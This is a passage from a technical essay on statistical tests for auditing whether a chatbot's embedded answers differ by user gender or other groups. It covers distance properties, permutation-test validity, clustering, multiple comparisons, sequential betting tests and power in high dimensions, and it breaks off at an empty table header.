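Cosine dissimilarity also fails in less symmetrical cases. Suppose all answers are 20° from a common centre. Answers to women split evenly between clusters to the left and right of the centre, and answers to men between clusters above and below it. The two groups again have the same average, so the cosine energy distance is zero, although no two answers are close to opposite. The Euclidean energy distance is 0.28. The cosine energy distance would also be zero if a chatbot's answers to women varied mainly in topic and its answers to men mainly in tone, around the same average.

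### When the angle works

The angle detects more group differences than its cosine, including the one in the four-cluster example. Lyons (2019) proves in *Strong Negative Type in Spheres* that the angle has strong negative type on any set of unit vectors that contains at most one pair of exactly opposite points. The proof shows that the energy distance for angles is 2π times the average, over all hemispheres, of the squared difference between the two groups' shares in the hemisphere. If a group's distribution is unchanged when every point moves to its opposite, almost every hemisphere contains exactly half the group. Any two such distributions therefore have an energy distance of zero, as groups A and B do on the circle.

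An auditor can check for a safe case by looking for a vector that has a positive inner product with every embedding. The average embedding is a natural one to try. If such a vector exists, all the embeddings lie in one open hemisphere, so no two are opposite. The check covers only the sampled answers, so passing it is evidence, but not proof, that the same holds for the model's other possible answers.

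Liu and Xu (2026), in *Strong Negative Type of Star-Shaped Manifolds*, extend the theorem from spheres to surfaces such as ellipsoids. For distances that depend only on direction from a centre, they prove that strong negative type also requires that no two points lie in the same direction. Embeddings that the auditor hasn't scaled to unit length can violate this condition, because two of them may differ only in length. The angle between those two is zero, so neither the angle nor its cosine can detect the difference.

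### Repairing a distance with a power

Lyons shows that a distance d with negative type can be repaired by raising it to any power r strictly between 0 and 1, which gives it strong negative type. Cosine dissimilarity doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, which the original paper assumes, but *Second Errata to "Distance Covariance in Metric Spaces"* (Lyons, 2021) extends the result to such cases. The square root of cosine dissimilarity is Euclidean distance between the unit vectors divided by √2, so the auditor can use Euclidean distance on those vectors. Taking the square root of the angle also works, and raises the energy distance in the circle example from 0 to 0.73.

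The power r should not be too close to 0 or 1. In the circle example, cosine dissimilarity raised to the power r gives an energy distance of 2 − 2^r, which is 0.59 for r = 0.5, 0.13 for r = 0.9 and 0.014 for r = 0.99. All three are above zero, as the theorem requires, but the last would be hard to distinguish from noise. A power close to 0 makes all distinct answers almost equally far apart, so the statistic ignores how similar they are.

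Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences in each coordinate, also needs the repair. Its energy distance is the sum of the energy distances of the separate coordinates, so it misses differences in how coordinates vary together. Suppose women's embeddings are (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability, and men's are (0, 1) or (1, 0) with equal probability. Each coordinate has the same distribution in both groups, so the Manhattan energy distance is zero. Using the square root of Manhattan distance instead gives an energy distance of 0.59.

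The repair works only for distances that already have negative type. The largest difference in any one coordinate, another standard distance, does not have negative type in three or more dimensions.

### Edit distance and Wasserstein distance

An auditor might prefer to compare texts directly, using edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Edit distance lacks negative type, as a few short strings show. Suppose women receive "ab" or "ba" with equal probability, and men receive "a", "bb" or "aba" with equal probability. Every woman's string is one edit away from every man's, while two different strings from the same group are always two edits apart. The average distance is 1 between groups, 1 within the women's group and 4/3 within the men's, so the energy distance is 2 − 1 − 4/3 = −1/3. If the men receive only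 "a" and "bb", with equal probability, it is zero. The letters can stand for whole words, so edit distance over words also lacks negative type.

Lyons's repair does not apply here, but a small enough power r works for any fixed, finite set of strings. This is because all distances between different strings approach 1 as r approaches 0, and the 0/1 distance has strong negative type. For the five strings above, the energy distance between the two groups becomes positive when r is below about 0.78. A larger set may need a smaller power, so an auditor can't safely choose one from this example.

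Wasserstein distance measures the least effort needed to rearrange one distribution into another. It suits an audit in which each answer is a collection of vectors, such as one per word, instead of a single embedding. If each answer is a distribution on a line, Wasserstein distance equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. This is an L¹ distance, the continuous form of Manhattan distance, and like Manhattan distance it has negative type but not strong negative type. The version that minimises squared movement and then takes the square root is better on a line. It equals the L² distance between quantile functions, and Lyons proves that L² spaces have strong negative type.

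Ordinary Wasserstein distance also lacks negative type in two dimensions. Suppose each answer is a pair of equally weighted corners of a unit square. Women receive one of the two diagonal pairs at random, and men receive one of the four pairs that share a side at random. The average distance is 0.5 between groups, 0.5 within the women's group and about 0.60 within the men's, so the energy distance is about −0.10.

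| Distance | Negative type | Strong negative type |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Yes | Yes |
| Cosine dissimilarity on unit vectors | Yes | No |
| Angle between unit vectors | Yes | If at most one pair of points is opposite |
| Manhattan, two or more dimensions | Yes | No |
| Largest coordinate difference, three or more dimensions | No | No |
| Edit distance | No | No |
| Wasserstein, distributions on a line | Yes | No |
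| Wasserstein with squared movement, distributions on a line | Yes | Yes |
| Wasserstein, distributions in a plane | No | No |

### Counting the answers inside a ball

Several newer statistics don't need the distance to have strong negative type, because they depend on which answers lie within a certain distance of a given answer rather than on average distances.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Metric Distributional Discrepancy in Metric Space*, take each answer in turn as the centre of a ball and use its distance to another answer as the radius. They compare the share of each group inside the ball with the share of all answers inside it. Metric distributional discrepancy (MDD) averages the squared differences over all such balls and weights each group by its size:

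MDD = Σ_k p_k E[(F_k(X, X′) − F(X, X′))²].

Here F_k(X, X′) is the share of group k inside the ball centred at X with X′ on its edge, and F(X, X′) is the share of all answers inside it. In the circle example, the ball centred at 0° with a radius of 90° contains half of group A and all of group B. Over all balls, the discrepancy is 3/64, or about 0.05. Cosine dissimilarity, angle and Euclidean distance all give this value, because they rank unit vectors in the same order from any centre and so produce the same balls.

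For MDD, the distance must be "directionally limited", which roughly means that only a bounded number of points can lie around a centre in clearly different directions. Spaces with a fixed, finite number of dimensions satisfy this, but an infinite set of mutually perpendicular vectors does not. Any finite set of texts also satisfies it, so edit distance on texts of limited length meets the condition.

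No statistic was best in every simulated setting. Pan and colleagues compared MDD with distance covariance and HHG, an earlier test that also counts points in balls. They generated 200 samples for each setting and tested at the 0.05 threshold. The table shows the share of samples in which each test rejected independence, with 40 observations per sample.

| Data | Number of groups | MDD | Distance covariance | HHG |
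|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical coordinates with heavy-tailed noise | 2 | 0.385 | 0.240 | 0.380 |
| Directions clustered around a centre | 2 | 0.595 | 0.575 | 0.590 |
| Bell curves with different averages | 2 | 0.535 | 0.685 | 0.375 |
| Spherical coordinates with heavy-tailed noise | 5 | 0.925 | 0.240 | 0.940 |
| Directions clustered around a centre | 5 | 0.410 | 0.230 | 0.185 |
| Bell curves with different averages | 5 | 0.840 | 0.825 | 0.360 |

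With two groups, distance covariance was better at detecting a plain shift in the average, and MDD was better on the first kind of spherical data. The small gaps mean little, since with 200 samples the standard error of each figure is up to 0.035. The large gap with five groups is harder to interpret because Pan and colleagues don't say how they coded the groups for distance covariance. If they used the numbers 1 to 5, the coding itself could have reduced the test's power. Results were also mixed in their analysis of brain scans from 373 people. MDD detected a dependence between the shape of the left hippocampus and a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease (p = 0.022), which distance covariance missed (p = 0.206). For the right hippocampus, only distance covariance detected a dependence on gender (p = 0.036, compared with p = 0.248 for MDD).

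### Distance profiles

The distance profile of an answer is the distribution of distances from that answer to the model's other answers. If women and men receive the same distribution of answers, the same share of each group's answers lies within any given distance of any reference answer. Distance-profile tests can detect every group difference only if the reverse also holds, which requires these shares, called ball probabilities, to determine the whole distribution.

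Zhou and Müller (2025), in *Association and Independence Test for Random Objects*, show that either strong negative type or a doubling condition is sufficient. The doubling condition says that doubling a ball's radius multiplies its probability by no more than some fixed constant. However, their theorem that the dependence measure is zero only under independence also assumes that the distances have a continuous joint density. The distance between two group labels is either 0 or 1 and has no density, so the theorem does not cover an audit of groups such as women and men.

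*DIPMIND* (Chen and Dubey, 2024) requires the doubling condition only in the limit as the radius shrinks to zero. This version allows discrete data in which every possible value has at least some minimum probability, such as group labels and repeated answers. Chen and Dubey prove that a permutation version of their test controls false positives and detects dependence in large samples. HHG is a special case of their family of tests. In their simulations, distance-profile tests often outperformed distance covariance, for example when the data contained outliers.

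### The nearest-neighbour coefficient

Hörmann and Strenger-Galvis (2025), in *Quantifying and testing dependence to categorical variables*, use even less of the distance information. For each answer, they find the single closest other answer and record the groups of both. If the embeddings are independent of the group, an answer to a woman is no more likely than an answer to a man to have a woman's answer as its nearest neighbour. With K groups, p̂ₖₗ as the share of answers from group k whose nearest neighbour is from group l, and p̂ₖ and q̂ₗ as the row and column totals of these shares, the coefficient is

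ψ̂ = (1/(K − 1)) Σₖₗ (p̂ₖₗ − p̂ₖq̂ₗ)² / (p̂ₖq̂ₗ).

With unlimited data, the coefficient is 0 only under independence and 1 only if the embedding determines the group. In large samples, a rescaled version follows a chi-squared distribution under independence, so the auditor doesn't need to shuffle labels. On 10,000 observations, Hörmann and Strenger-Galvis's test took 0.01 seconds, while distance correlation with 500 shuffles took 114 seconds.

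The faster nearest-neighbour test can be much less powerful. Suppose half of a chatbot's possible answers go to women 60% of the time and the other half go to women 40% of the time. An auditor who knew which answers were in which half would need roughly 100 answers to detect the pattern about half the time. The nearest-neighbour test would need about 3,600 for the same power, because the labels of nearest neighbours have a correlation of only 0.2², or 0.04. The coefficient does better when the groups alternate in fine bands. In Hörmann and Strenger-Galvis's simulations, it was the most powerful of five statistics on a striped pattern, but no method was best in every setting.

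The coefficient also assumes that every answer has a unique nearest neighbour. Chatbots often repeat the same refusal or one-line answer, and the repeats have identical embeddings, so an answer can have several nearest neighbours at a distance of zero. The result then depends on how the software breaks ties. If it chooses the tied answer whose row is closest in the file, and the file lists all women before all men, it will mostly pair women with women and men with men. The test may then reject independence for a chatbot whose answers don't depend on gender. Breaking ties at random avoids this error. Hörmann and Strenger-Galvis regard uniqueness as a convenience, not essential to the theory, but they don't specify a rule for ties.

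### What the encoder discards

All of these guarantees concern embeddings. If a model's texts have the same distribution in every group, so do their embeddings, and a difference between embeddings is therefore evidence of a difference between texts. But texts can differ between groups even when their embeddings do not. For example, an encoder that averages word vectors gives "the manager thanked the assistant" and "the assistant thanked the manager" the same embedding. If women always received the first sentence and men the second, energy distance, MDD and every other measure of group difference computed from these embeddings would be zero. An encoder that takes account of word order could separate the groups perfectly, so two auditors who applied the same test to the same texts could reach opposite results if they used different encoders.

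Many encoders also ignore text beyond a maximum length, so an audit of long career advice could miss a difference in the final recommendations. Even when an encoder keeps a difference, it can make it very small. If changing the salary in an answer moves its embedding by at most ε, then a model whose answers differ between groups only in salary has a Euclidean energy distance of at most 2ε between the groups' embeddings. Strong negative type ensures that this distance is nonzero when the embedding distributions differ, but ordinary variation in wording may hide it in any realistic sample.

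Using several encoders reduces the risk that all of them discard the same information. The auditor can join the embeddings of each answer into one long vector and run a single Euclidean test, which in principle detects any difference that at least one encoder preserves. The auditor should first put the encoders on comparable scales, since otherwise the one with the largest distances dominates the result. Running a separate test for each encoder instead, and reporting whichever one rejects, can raise the false-positive rate to as much as 0.20 with four encoders and a threshold of 0.05.

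Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, used four encoders in an audit that compared models rather than demographic groups. They wanted to know whether companies had built their own policies, such as avoiding certain political topics, into their chatbots. They asked eight models the same 100 questions on topics sensitive in China, embedded the answers and measured each model's average cosine distance from the others. DeepSeek-R1 on its maker's own website deviated significantly, while the version hosted by Amazon did not. On 100 questions about US politics, neither version stood out.

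Their main encoder, INSTRUCTOR, takes a written instruction describing the topic of the audit, which changes the embeddings. They also ran three general-purpose encoders, BGE-large, all-mpnet-base-v2 and MiniLM-L6, to check that the findings did not depend on the choice of encoder. An auditor of group differences could run the same check, but cannot tell from results about refusals on political topics which encoder preserves a salary gap or a change of tone.

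A more direct check is to plant a known difference and see whether the test finds it. Arbabi and Kerschbaum did this by fine-tuning a small Llama model on mixtures of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The measured deviation grew as the share of DeepSeek answers rose from 25% to 100%. In a gender audit, the auditor could randomly split one group's answers into two halves, raise every salary in one half by a fixed amount, then run the test. If the test rarely detects this difference, a failure to reject on the real data is weak evidence that the model recommends the same salaries to women and men.

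## When a permutation p-value can be trusted

A permutation test of independence keeps its false-positive rate at or below the chosen threshold only if the data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the group labels leaves the joint distribution unchanged when the null hypothesis is true. If the data are exchangeable, this limit holds for any distance, encoder or number of answers. An auditor can easily break this condition, for example by collecting many answers for each name and shuffling them as if they were unrelated.

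### Two meanings of "distribution-free"

Statisticians use "distribution-free" in two senses. In the weaker sense, a test assumes no particular shape for the data, such as a bell curve. In the stronger sense, the statistic has the same distribution under the null hypothesis whatever the data look like, so one table of thresholds serves every audit. Energy distance and distance covariance are distribution-free only in the weaker sense. Aleksić and Milošević (2025) note this for energy distance in *Two-Sample Testing with Missing Data via Energy Distance*, and Deb and Sen (2019) note it for distance covariance in *Multivariate Rank-based Distribution-free Nonparametric Testing using Measure Transportation*.

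A limit theorem that Lyons proves shows why. If embedding and group are independent, then as the number of answers n grows, n × dCov² behaves like

λ₁Z₁² + λ₂Z₂² + λ₃Z₃² + …,

where the Zᵢ are independent standard normal variables. The weights λᵢ depend on the distribution of the embeddings, which the auditor doesn't know. Dividing by the average distance between embeddings and the average distance between labels gives the statistic an average of 1 under independence, but the threshold still varies. With two groups and a model that has only two possible answers, there is a single weight and the 0.05 threshold is 3.84. If the weight is instead spread equally over 100 directions, the threshold is 1.24. An auditor who used 1.24 for the two-answer model would reject a true null hypothesis 26% of the time.

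Deb and Sen construct versions that are distribution-free in the stronger sense. They match the n embeddings one-to-one with n fixed points spread evenly over a cube, minimizing the total squared distance, and compute the usual statistic from those points. The guarantee requires continuous distributions, so it doesn't hold when a chatbot repeats the same refusal, and finding the best match can take on the order of n³ steps. A permutation test avoids both problems because it computes its threshold from the observed data.

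### The algorithm and its proof

The test has four steps.

1. Choose the encoder, the distance and the statistic T before looking at the answers.
2. Compute T for the real labels. Call the result T₀.
3. Shuffle the labels at random N times and compute T each time, giving T₁, …, T_N.
4. Report p = (1 + the number of shuffles with Tₖ ≥ T₀)/(N + 1).

Adding one to both the numerator and the denominator counts the real labelling as one of the possible labellings. Stone points out that the formula Székely and Rizzo used in 2004 omits this step and can therefore give a p-value of zero, which is never correct.

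If the data are exchangeable, the real labelling is one more random shuffle, so T₀ is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 values. With 999 shuffles, p is at most 0.05 only if T₀ is among the 50 largest of 1,000 values, which has a probability of at most 5%. Ties can only lower that probability. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) gives a general version of this argument. The argument doesn't depend on the sample size, the dimension or the properties of the distance, so even edit distance, which lacks negative type, gives a valid p-value.

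The argument holds only if undoing a permitted shuffle, or doing two in a row, gives another permitted shuffle. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (2019) identifies this requirement as the key to the proof. Shuffling all the labels meets it, and so does shuffling labels only among answers to the same prompt. Throwing out shuffles that happen to resemble the real labelling violates it and tends to make p too small.

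A permutation test is, strictly, a test of exchangeability, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. A rejection can therefore mean that the groups' embeddings differ, or that the data were not exchangeable for some other reason.

### The smallest possible p-value

With four answers, two to women and two to men, the p-value can't be below 1/3, because there are only three distinct ways to split the answers into two pairs. In the earlier four-point example, the real split has the largest energy distance of the three, and p is still 1/3. Running 9,999 random shuffles doesn't help, because about a third of them reproduce the real split.

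### Many answers for each name

Suppose an auditor chooses 50 women's names and 50 men's names and collects 20 answers per name, 2,000 in all. Even if gender doesn't affect the model's answers, individual names may, perhaps because some suggest an older user. Answers for the same name then resemble each other, and the sample contains less information than 2,000 independent answers.

The design effect, a formula from survey statistics that *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, measures the loss. With m answers per name and a correlation of ρ between answers for the same name, the variance of an average grows by a factor of

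1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For m = 20 answers per name and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 2,000 answers provide about as much information as 690 independent ones. With 100 names and the same ρ, collecting more answers per name can never raise that equivalent number above 1,000.

The same factor applies to energy distance if ρ is the proportion by which answers for the same name are closer together, on average, than answers for different names. So if answers for the same name are 10% closer and gender has no effect, the expected energy distance (with self-distances included) is 2.9 times what the auditor would expect from shuffling individual answers. If the embeddings vary in only one direction, a test at the 0.05 threshold falsely rejects about 25% of the time. If they vary equally in ten directions, and names affect all ten equally, it falsely rejects about 79% of the time.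 The false rejection rate rises with more directions because the statistic varies less around its average, so a 2.9-fold increase is more likely to push it past the rejection threshold.

Clustering can have large effects. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark, where many questions concern the same passage, and raised it by 10% on another. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) re-analysed an audit that paired each of up to 2,700 biographies with up to 116 survey questions. After correction for repeated questions and biographies, the large effects of ideology remained significant, but several small effects of race and age did not.

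The remedy is to shuffle whole names, so that all 20 answers for a name keep the same label. The number of names then sets the smallest possible p-value. With three names per gender, p can't get as low as 0.05, however many answers are collected, and with one name per gender it is always 1. An auditor who has only "Ashley" and "Brian" can still shuffle individual answers, provided each comes from a separate query, but the test then shows only whether the model treats those two names differently, not whether gender is the reason.

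Shuffling whole names also works with few names, unlike clustered standard errors, a common alternative that corrects the variance by formula. *GYROval* reports that clustered standard errors give false-positive rates of 8% to 12% at a nominal 5% when there are only 11 to 20 clusters. Paraphrases should be grouped just as repeated answers are. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), for example, treats a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer to them as one unit.

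### An audit with two billion data points

In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) faced an extreme version of this problem. They inserted the names of 984 politicians, 228 countries and 1,200 companies into thousands of sentence templates, and had 16 models classify the sentences in three languages using four prompt styles. Each sentence contained enough information to determine the right label, so the name should have made no difference. The audit produced about 1.9 billion data points, including 796,800 for each politician.

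Before testing, they reduced the scores to one number per entity. For each template, they measured how many standard deviations an entity's score was from the average across all entities, then averaged the results over templates and settings. They did this to avoid pseudoreplication, the error of counting repeated measurements of one unit as separate units. If they had treated every classification as independent, a difference of 0.0002 standard deviations between female and male politicians would have been significant.

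With the politician as the unit of analysis, women still scored higher than men (0.075 compared with −0.019, p < 0.01), a gap of almost one standard deviation. The paper reports many such comparisons and describes no correction for multiple testing, but a gap this large between roughly 200 women and 800 men would remain significant after any ordinary correction. It is less certain that gender causes the gap, because the models also favoured left-wing politicians, and about 55% of the women in the sample were left of centre, compared with 39% of the men. Shuffling gender labels only among politicians with the same alignment would control for this difference.

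### Prompts shared by both groups

In an audit with swapped prompts, both groups receive the same prompts, so the real labelling is balanced across prompts while most shuffles are not. Suppose a model gives each prompt its own fixed answer and ignores the name. The women's and men's embeddings are then identical, the energy distance (with self-distances included) is zero, and p is always 1. This test gives fewer false positives than its significance level allows, but it has less power, because the large differences between prompts make a small effect of gender harder to detect.

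Shuffling labels only among answers to the same prompt restores the balance. If each prompt has one answer for a woman and one for a man, each shuffle swaps or keeps the labels within each pair. The smallest possible p-value is 1/16 with five pairs and 1/32 with six, so an auditor needs at least six pairs to get a p-value below 0.05. Miller gives a similar example in which two models answer the same questions and their scores have a correlation of 0.5. Pairing the scores by question reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

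If every name appears in every prompt, the auditor can shuffle whole names across all prompts at once. This handles both problems because every name has the same set of prompts. The conclusion still covers only the prompts in the audit. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) uses the term "fixed-effect fallacy" for extending such a conclusion to prompts in general without allowing for the choice of prompts.

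The order of queries can also cause false positives. If an auditor sends all the women's prompts on Monday and all the men's on Friday, and the provider updates the model on Wednesday, the test may detect the update. Sending the queries in random order prevents this. Missing answers can cause false positives too. If the service drops long answers on Monday but not on Friday, the women's remaining answers will be shorter even if the model treats everyone alike. Aleksić and Milošević warn that energy tests run only on complete cases can fail to control the false positive rate when data are not missing at random.

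### Pairwise similarities as data

Some audits compute the similarity of every pair of answers and run an ordinary test on the similarities. Fifty answers give 1,225 pairs, but each answer appears in 49 of them, so one unusual answer affects 49 data points.

Suppose an auditor tests whether women's answers resemble each other more than men's do, using 50 answers per group. If half of the variation in similarity comes from how unusual each answer is, a t-test that treats the pairs as independent understates the standard error by a factor of five, so it rejects a true null hypothesis about 70% of the time. The auditor can get a valid p-value for the same comparison by shuffling the labels of the answers, not of the pairs, and recomputing the average similarities after each shuffle.

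### Attributes inferred with error

An auditor who studies real conversations often has to infer users' gender or race. If the labelling errors are random, the test stays valid but loses power. When software mislabels 20% of women and 20% of men in equal-sized groups, the difference between the labelled groups shrinks to 0.6 of its true size, and the energy distance shrinks to 0.6², or 0.36, of its true size. The auditor then needs roughly 2.8 times as many answers to regain the lost power.

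Errors in the inferred label are worse when they are related to the chatbot's answers. Suppose software guesses gender from how formally a user writes, and the chatbot matches its users' formality. The inferred gender and the embeddings will be dependent even if women and men write equally formally and receive the same answers. The test correctly rejects independence between the embeddings and the inferred label, but the auditor can't conclude from this that the embeddings depend on users' actual gender.

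More data doesn't solve this problem. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that regressions on inferred race estimate mixtures of the groups' effects. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) finds that an estimator that weights people by their probability of belonging to each group is biased, even in large samples, if outcomes still depend on race among people with the same observed features.

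*Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) argues that keeping each person's group probabilities is sometimes better than assigning everyone to their most likely group. On 30,162 records with race hidden, its estimate of the income disparity that the probabilities identified best was 0.034 (standard error 0.017), compared with 0.028 from the true labels. Distance covariance can use such probabilities directly as the attribute, but the result still applies to the inferred attribute rather than the true one.

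### Testing many groups and prompts

With a threshold of 0.05, an auditor who tests 66 tasks separately has a 97% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent and the model treats everyone alike. In simulations reported in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), comparing just the six pairs among four equally good models gave at least one false positive 19% of the time.

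The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/66, or about 0.00076. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so an auditor can never reject. The auditor needs at least 1,319 shuffles. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/66, the next with 0.05/65, and so on until a test fails. It rejects at least as many hypotheses as Bonferroni and gives the same protection. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the rejections, which suits an auditor looking for tasks to investigate further. *evalci* (2026), a software package for evaluating language models, applies either method to every comparison, not just the ones a user wants to report.

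An auditor who only wants to know whether any task shows a difference can run a single permutation test. The statistic is the largest of the tasks' energy distances after they are put on a common scale, and each shuffle applies the same relabeling of names to every task. The same method lets the auditor use several encoders without inflating the false-positive rate.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can change an audit's conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran that changed only the names in applications for jobs, loans and medical triage. They registered 36 comparisons in advance, and none remained significant after correction. Whether the model rated or ranked the applications mattered about as much as the demographic signal. The correction also has to count tests the auditor ran and dropped,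 so *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends registering the set of tests beforehand and disclosing abandoned prompts.

### Repeated looks at a running audit

An auditor may compute a p-value after 50 answers, find it slightly too large, collect 50 more and test again. Each test is another chance for a false positive. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value indefinitely is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually. An auditor who adds shuffles until p falls below 0.05 makes a similar mistake. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) provides p-values that stay valid when the auditor decides the number of shuffles along the way.

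One remedy is to use a stricter threshold at each look, such as 0.05/(t(t + 1)) at look t. These thresholds add up to less than 0.05 however many looks the auditor takes, but by the tenth look the threshold is 0.00045. In *Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing*, Podkopaev, Blöbaum and colleagues (2022) found that such corrections greatly reduce power, and developed a test based on betting instead.

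To compare two groups by betting, the auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and takes new answers in pairs, one for a woman and one for a man. The auditor uses earlier answers to learn a score for how well an embedding fits each label. The bet wins if the real labels fit the new pair better than the swapped labels do, and loses if they fit worse. Under independence, both labellings are equally likely, so the average payoff is zero whatever the score, and the game is fair. After each pair, the wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ × payoff, where λ is the fraction staked. The auditor rejects independence when the wealth reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the chance of this ever happening in a fair game is at most 1 in 20, so the auditor can check after every pair and stop at any time. If the auditor stakes half the wealth each time and every payoff is 0.2, the wealth grows by 10% per pair and reaches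 20 after 32 pairs.

This flexibility reduces power when the sample size is fixed. In simulations with 500 observations, Podkopaev and colleagues found that an ordinary permutation test with HSIC detected dependence more often than the betting test. Betting is therefore most useful when the auditor can collect more answers or has to monitor a model continuously. It also tolerates some changes to the model during the audit, as long as the distribution of answers and the mix of groups don't change at the same time. Repeated names are still a problem, so each pair should use new names.

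For an audit of 66 tasks, the Bonferroni version rejects when the wealth on any one task reaches 66 × 20 = 1,320. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) show in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* that a test that multiplies the wealth across tasks can reject much sooner when many tasks show a difference. When only a few do, losses on the other tasks can cancel the gains, so they also propose a test that balances the two approaches.

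Some sequential audits lack such guarantees. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, test whether the gap in approval rates between two groups exceeds a regulator's tolerance, which is often a more practical question than whether the gap is exactly zero. But they describe their stopping rules as operational and don't claim exact control of false positives in finite samples. When a model's gap was close to the tolerance, their audits often used up the available queries without reaching a conclusion.

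## How well the tests detect differences in high-dimensional embeddings

An energy test with Euclidean distance detects any difference between two groups' embeddings, given enough answers. With a few hundred answers and a thousand dimensions, it detects a difference between the groups' averages far more easily than any other kind of difference, because in high dimensions all pairs of answers tend to be about equally far apart.

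### Consistency and the number of answers

A test is consistent if its power approaches one as the sample size n grows. The distance covariance test is consistent because, when embedding and attribute are dependent, n × dCov² grows without limit and eventually exceeds the rejection threshold (Edelmann, Fokianos and Pitsillou, 2017, *An Updated Literature Review of Distance Correlation*). This result assumes that the dimension stays fixed as n grows, and it does not show how many answers are enough.

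Suppose embeddings have 1,000 coordinates, each with independent standard normal noise. Men's answers form one clump, and women's answers split evenly between two clumps centred 5 units to either side of it. The women's clumps are ten standard deviations apart, so a histogram along the line between them would clearly show the difference. But the energy distance is 0.005. With 100 answers per group, its estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.02, and a test at the 0.05 threshold rejects independence about 8% of the time. With 1,000 answers per group, the test rejects about 75% of the time. If all the women's answers had instead moved 5 units in the same direction, the energy distance would be 0.56, and 100 answers per group would be more than enough to detect it.

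According to *Sharp Rates of MMD Empirical Estimation with Power Kernels* (2026), the error of an estimated energy distance does not depend strongly on the dimension. But when a difference leaves the averages unchanged, the true energy distance can be smaller than that error, which makes the difference hard to detect.

### Distance concentration

A squared Euclidean distance is a sum over coordinates. If the coordinates are weakly related, their variations largely cancel, and the sum stays close to its average. For independent standard normal coordinates, the standard deviation of the distance between two answers' embeddings is 76% of the average distance in one dimension but only 2.2% in 1,000 dimensions.

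Let τ² be the average squared distance between two answers, and let L = |x − y|²/τ² − 1 be the relative deviation from it. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Distance-Based and RKHS-Based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension*, build their analysis on an expansion of the distance for small L:

|x − y| = τ√(1 + L) ≈ τ(1 + L/2 − L²/8).

Keeping only the first-order term gives |x − y| ≈ τ/2 + |x − y|²/(2τ). The constant τ/2 cancels in the energy distance, which adds it twice and subtracts it twice. If μ_X and μ_Y are the average embeddings of the two groups, the squared distances satisfy

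2E|X − Y|² − E|X − X′|² − E|Y − Y′|² = 2|μ_X − μ_Y|²,

because the variances within the groups cancel. Dividing by 2τ gives

energy distance ≈ |μ_X − μ_Y|²/τ.

Cosine dissimilarity reduces to the averages exactly, and Euclidean distance does so approximately when distances concentrate.

Differences in spread enter through the next term. Langmore (2025), in *Moment Expansions of the Energy Distance*, works it out for groups whose embeddings vary about equally in all directions. If the averages are equal, the energy distance is approximately

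[2‖C‖² + (tr C)²]/(4τ³),

where C is the difference between the two groups' covariance matrices, ‖C‖² is the sum of its squared entries and tr C is the difference in total variance. With 1,000 standard normal coordinates, 4τ³ is about 358,000. In the example with two clumps, the numerator is 3 × 625, which gives the energy distance of 0.005. A difference in total variance adds up over coordinates before it is squared, so it can still be detectable if most coordinates change in the same direction. Differences in correlation usually contribute much less, unless they extend across a large share of the coordinates. Differences in shape that leave averages and covariances unchanged appear only in later terms.

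### When one group's answers vary more

Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, simulated groups of 70 and 30 observations with 500 moderately correlated coordinates. Energy and MMD tests detected a small shift in the averages but had very little power when one group's standard deviations were 5% larger. According to the expansion, the shift they used, 0.125 in every coordinate, adds about 0.25 to the energy distance, well above the sampling noise of about 0.06. A 5% larger standard deviation in every coordinate adds about 0.02, which is too small to distinguish reliably from the noise.

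The distances still show the difference in spread clearly. The average distance is about 31.6 within the less varied group, 32.4 between groups and 33.2 within the more varied group. The between-group average is therefore 0.80 above the first group's average and 0.78 below the second's. Energy distance adds these gaps with opposite signs, so they nearly cancel, leaving only 0.02. *On High-Dimensional Change-Point Detection Based on Pairwise Distances* (2025) avoids this cancellation by squaring the two gaps before adding them. An auditor can also use a permutation test to compare the two within-group averages directly. Here they differ by about 1.6, nearly six times the sampling noise.

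### What the high-dimensional theorems cover

Zhu and colleagues apply the expansion to both tables of distances in distance covariance. If the embedding has coordinates zᵢ and the other variable has coordinates aⱼ, then

dCov² ≈ (1/(τ_Z τ_A)) Σᵢⱼ cov(zᵢ, aⱼ)²,

where τ_Z and τ_A are the typical distances for the two variables. Only linear relationships between single coordinates remain. The theorem assumes that both dimensions grow, that each coordinate's variance stays within fixed bounds and that coordinates are only weakly dependent. The sample size must stay fixed or grow slowly. For independent coordinates, n² has to be small compared with both dimensions.

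In their simulations, the effect appeared well before a thousand dimensions. They made each coordinate of one vector the square of the matching coordinate of the other, a perfect dependence with zero correlation. The table shows power with 60 observations at the 0.05 threshold.

| Test | 5 dimensions | 30 dimensions, independent coordinates | 30 dimensions, correlated coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
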